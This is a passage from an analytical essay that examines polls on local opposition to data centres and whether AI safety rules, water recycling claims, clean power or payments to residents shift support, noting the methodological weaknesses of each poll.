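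The best evidence that AI itself matters to people's views of a data centre comes from the AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. When the choice was between no data centre and one with no AI-specific rules, 57% would keep it out and 21% would allow it. With AI safety rules attached, 38% would keep it out and 47% would allow it. AI safety rules do nothing about water or electricity, so people who cared only about local effects should have answered both questions the same way.

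The result is weaker than it looks, however. The institute doesn't say whether separate random groups answered the two questions, and people who see both can tell that the rules are supposed to make a difference. Respondents may also have taken "guardrails" to mean tighter regulation of every kind, including of pollution and prices.

The institute also overstates its case. It calls 47% "majority support". It says that 72% and 77% of the two parties' voters would accept a data centre with safety rules, which is hard to reconcile with 47% overall. The party figures seem to come from another question, in which voters preferred a data centre with rules to one without by 74% to 6%. That question had no option to reject both.

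The Rainey Center, a policy organisation, argues that opposition rests on "misinformation" and "crumbles when voters get the facts". In May 2026 it told 1,010 registered voters that modern data centres recycle water much as car washes do, that many reuse the same water for up to 10 years, and that some newer ones need very little. In response, 37% said this made them more supportive and 6% said less, a net shift of +31 points (*Rainey Center's Data Centers*, 2026). The table gives the shifts for this and other statements.

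| What voters heard about | Net shift towards support |
| --- | --- |
| Upgrades to the local electricity grid | +33 |
| Water recycling | +31 |
| Community funds, local jobs and better infrastructure | +28 |
| A pledge that technology companies will supply their own power | +22 |

These numbers can't be read as a 31-point rise in support, because the 37% includes people who already liked data centres and now liked them more. At the start, 29% of the sample had a favourable view, so as few as 8% of voters could have started without a favourable view and moved towards support. The poll also had no comparison group, and people who have just heard a reassuring fact may say they are reassured out of politeness.

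A better test would ask the same question before and after people see the arguments. The Rainey Center did this only for AI in general. At the start, 57% were more concerned about the risks of AI than excited by its opportunities. After a series of questions about AI and jobs, which included arguments against respondents' fears, the figure was 59%. Reassurance had no visible effect when the pollsters measured opinion instead of asking people whether their views had changed.

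The water statement was also one-sided. It described what many facilities do without saying whether a particular town would get one of them, and a resident could later learn that the local project uses evaporative cooling. Opposing campaigners could choose facts that push opinion the other way. Voters' awareness of data centre construction grew across all three of the Rainey Center's polls between February and May, while other pollsters found growing opposition. The information people come across therefore doesn't seem to be winning them over.

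Running data centres on clean power might make people more willing to accept them. *Global Strategy Group's Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) says voters are "deeply receptive" to data centres that run on wind and solar. The memo was written for Climate Power, a campaign group that wants more wind and solar whatever happens to data centres. In the Rainey Center's poll, solar power with batteries was the most popular choice for a nearby data centre, though only 25% chose it. People who prefer solar to gas may still oppose the data centre itself.

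### When people don't believe the promise

Almost all these tests ask people to suppose that a benefit will arrive. In a real dispute, residents have to decide whether it will. Suppose a resident expects a data centre to cost her *C* in money and nuisance, and a developer promises her a benefit worth *B*. If she thinks there is a probability *p* that he will deliver, the offer is worth accepting only when

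*p* × *B* > *C*

If she would accept a guaranteed $10,000 but sees only a one in four chance of being paid what the developer promises, the developer would have to promise more than $40,000. A promise that large may be less believable, which lowers *p* again. So a large offer from a distrusted company can fail where a smaller, guaranteed one would succeed.

Residents have good reason to doubt some promises, especially about jobs. George Mason University (2026) reports that data centres support about 74,000 jobs in Virginia, but about 59,000 of them are temporary construction work. Each site has about 50 permanent jobs, half of them for contractors. Yue and Zeng (2026) report in *Data centers benefit better-off cities and towns more than rural areas* that the gains also go mainly to places that are already doing well, so struggling towns may have the least reason to expect jobs even though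 they need them most.

Tax revenue is more dependable, but it falls far short of $10,000 per resident. In July 2026 Virginia began taxing the electricity that data centres use at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year and would owe about $9.6 million. If all of that went to the 24,000 residents of the institute's median-sized county, each would get about $400 a year, reaching $10,000 after 25 years. A data centre ten times the size could pay that much in two and a half years, but it would also put more strain on the area.

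Legal guarantees can raise *p* without raising *B*. In the Rainey Center's poll, 61% wanted Congress to turn the technology companies' pledge on electricity into law, while 15% thought the voluntary version was enough. Two-thirds wanted developers to sign agreements on local hiring, infrastructure and payments before building. Some governments already have such rules. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports that Oregon was among the first states to make utilities charge data centres different prices from other industries, and that Virginia ties data centres to 14-year contracts so that households don't absorb the cost of new infrastructure.

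People also judge claims about a data centre by who makes them. Escalent, a market research firm, found that people rank data centre companies among the least credible voices on the subject and trust utilities and independent organisations significantly more. Escalent uses this finding to urge utilities to speak up, and it has a commercial interest in doing so because it would like utilities as clients. Still, the finding agrees with Third Way's group, which didn't believe O'Leary or Altman. A county auditor who reports how much the data centre paid last year would probably persuade more people than the company's own advertisement.

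But belief alone won't produce agreement. Third Way asked about a data centre with protections for water and bills already in place, and support was still only 43%. Support was 47% when the AI Policy Institute asked about one with safety rules, and a rebate of $10,000 would raise it to about 59% if people meant what they said. Voters in Virginia turned against data centres even where the revenue had held down property taxes and paid for schools, The Spokesman-Review reports. One possible reason is that people can see the buildings from the road but may not notice that they avoided a tax rise.

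Shared benefits can probably win over many people who are undecided or mildly opposed, if the money comes early and in a form they can see. Paying residents before construction would remove most of the need for trust. Based on the Virginia figures, though, about four in ten residents would still want more money or no data centre at all, even if a developer paid them $10,000 each up front.
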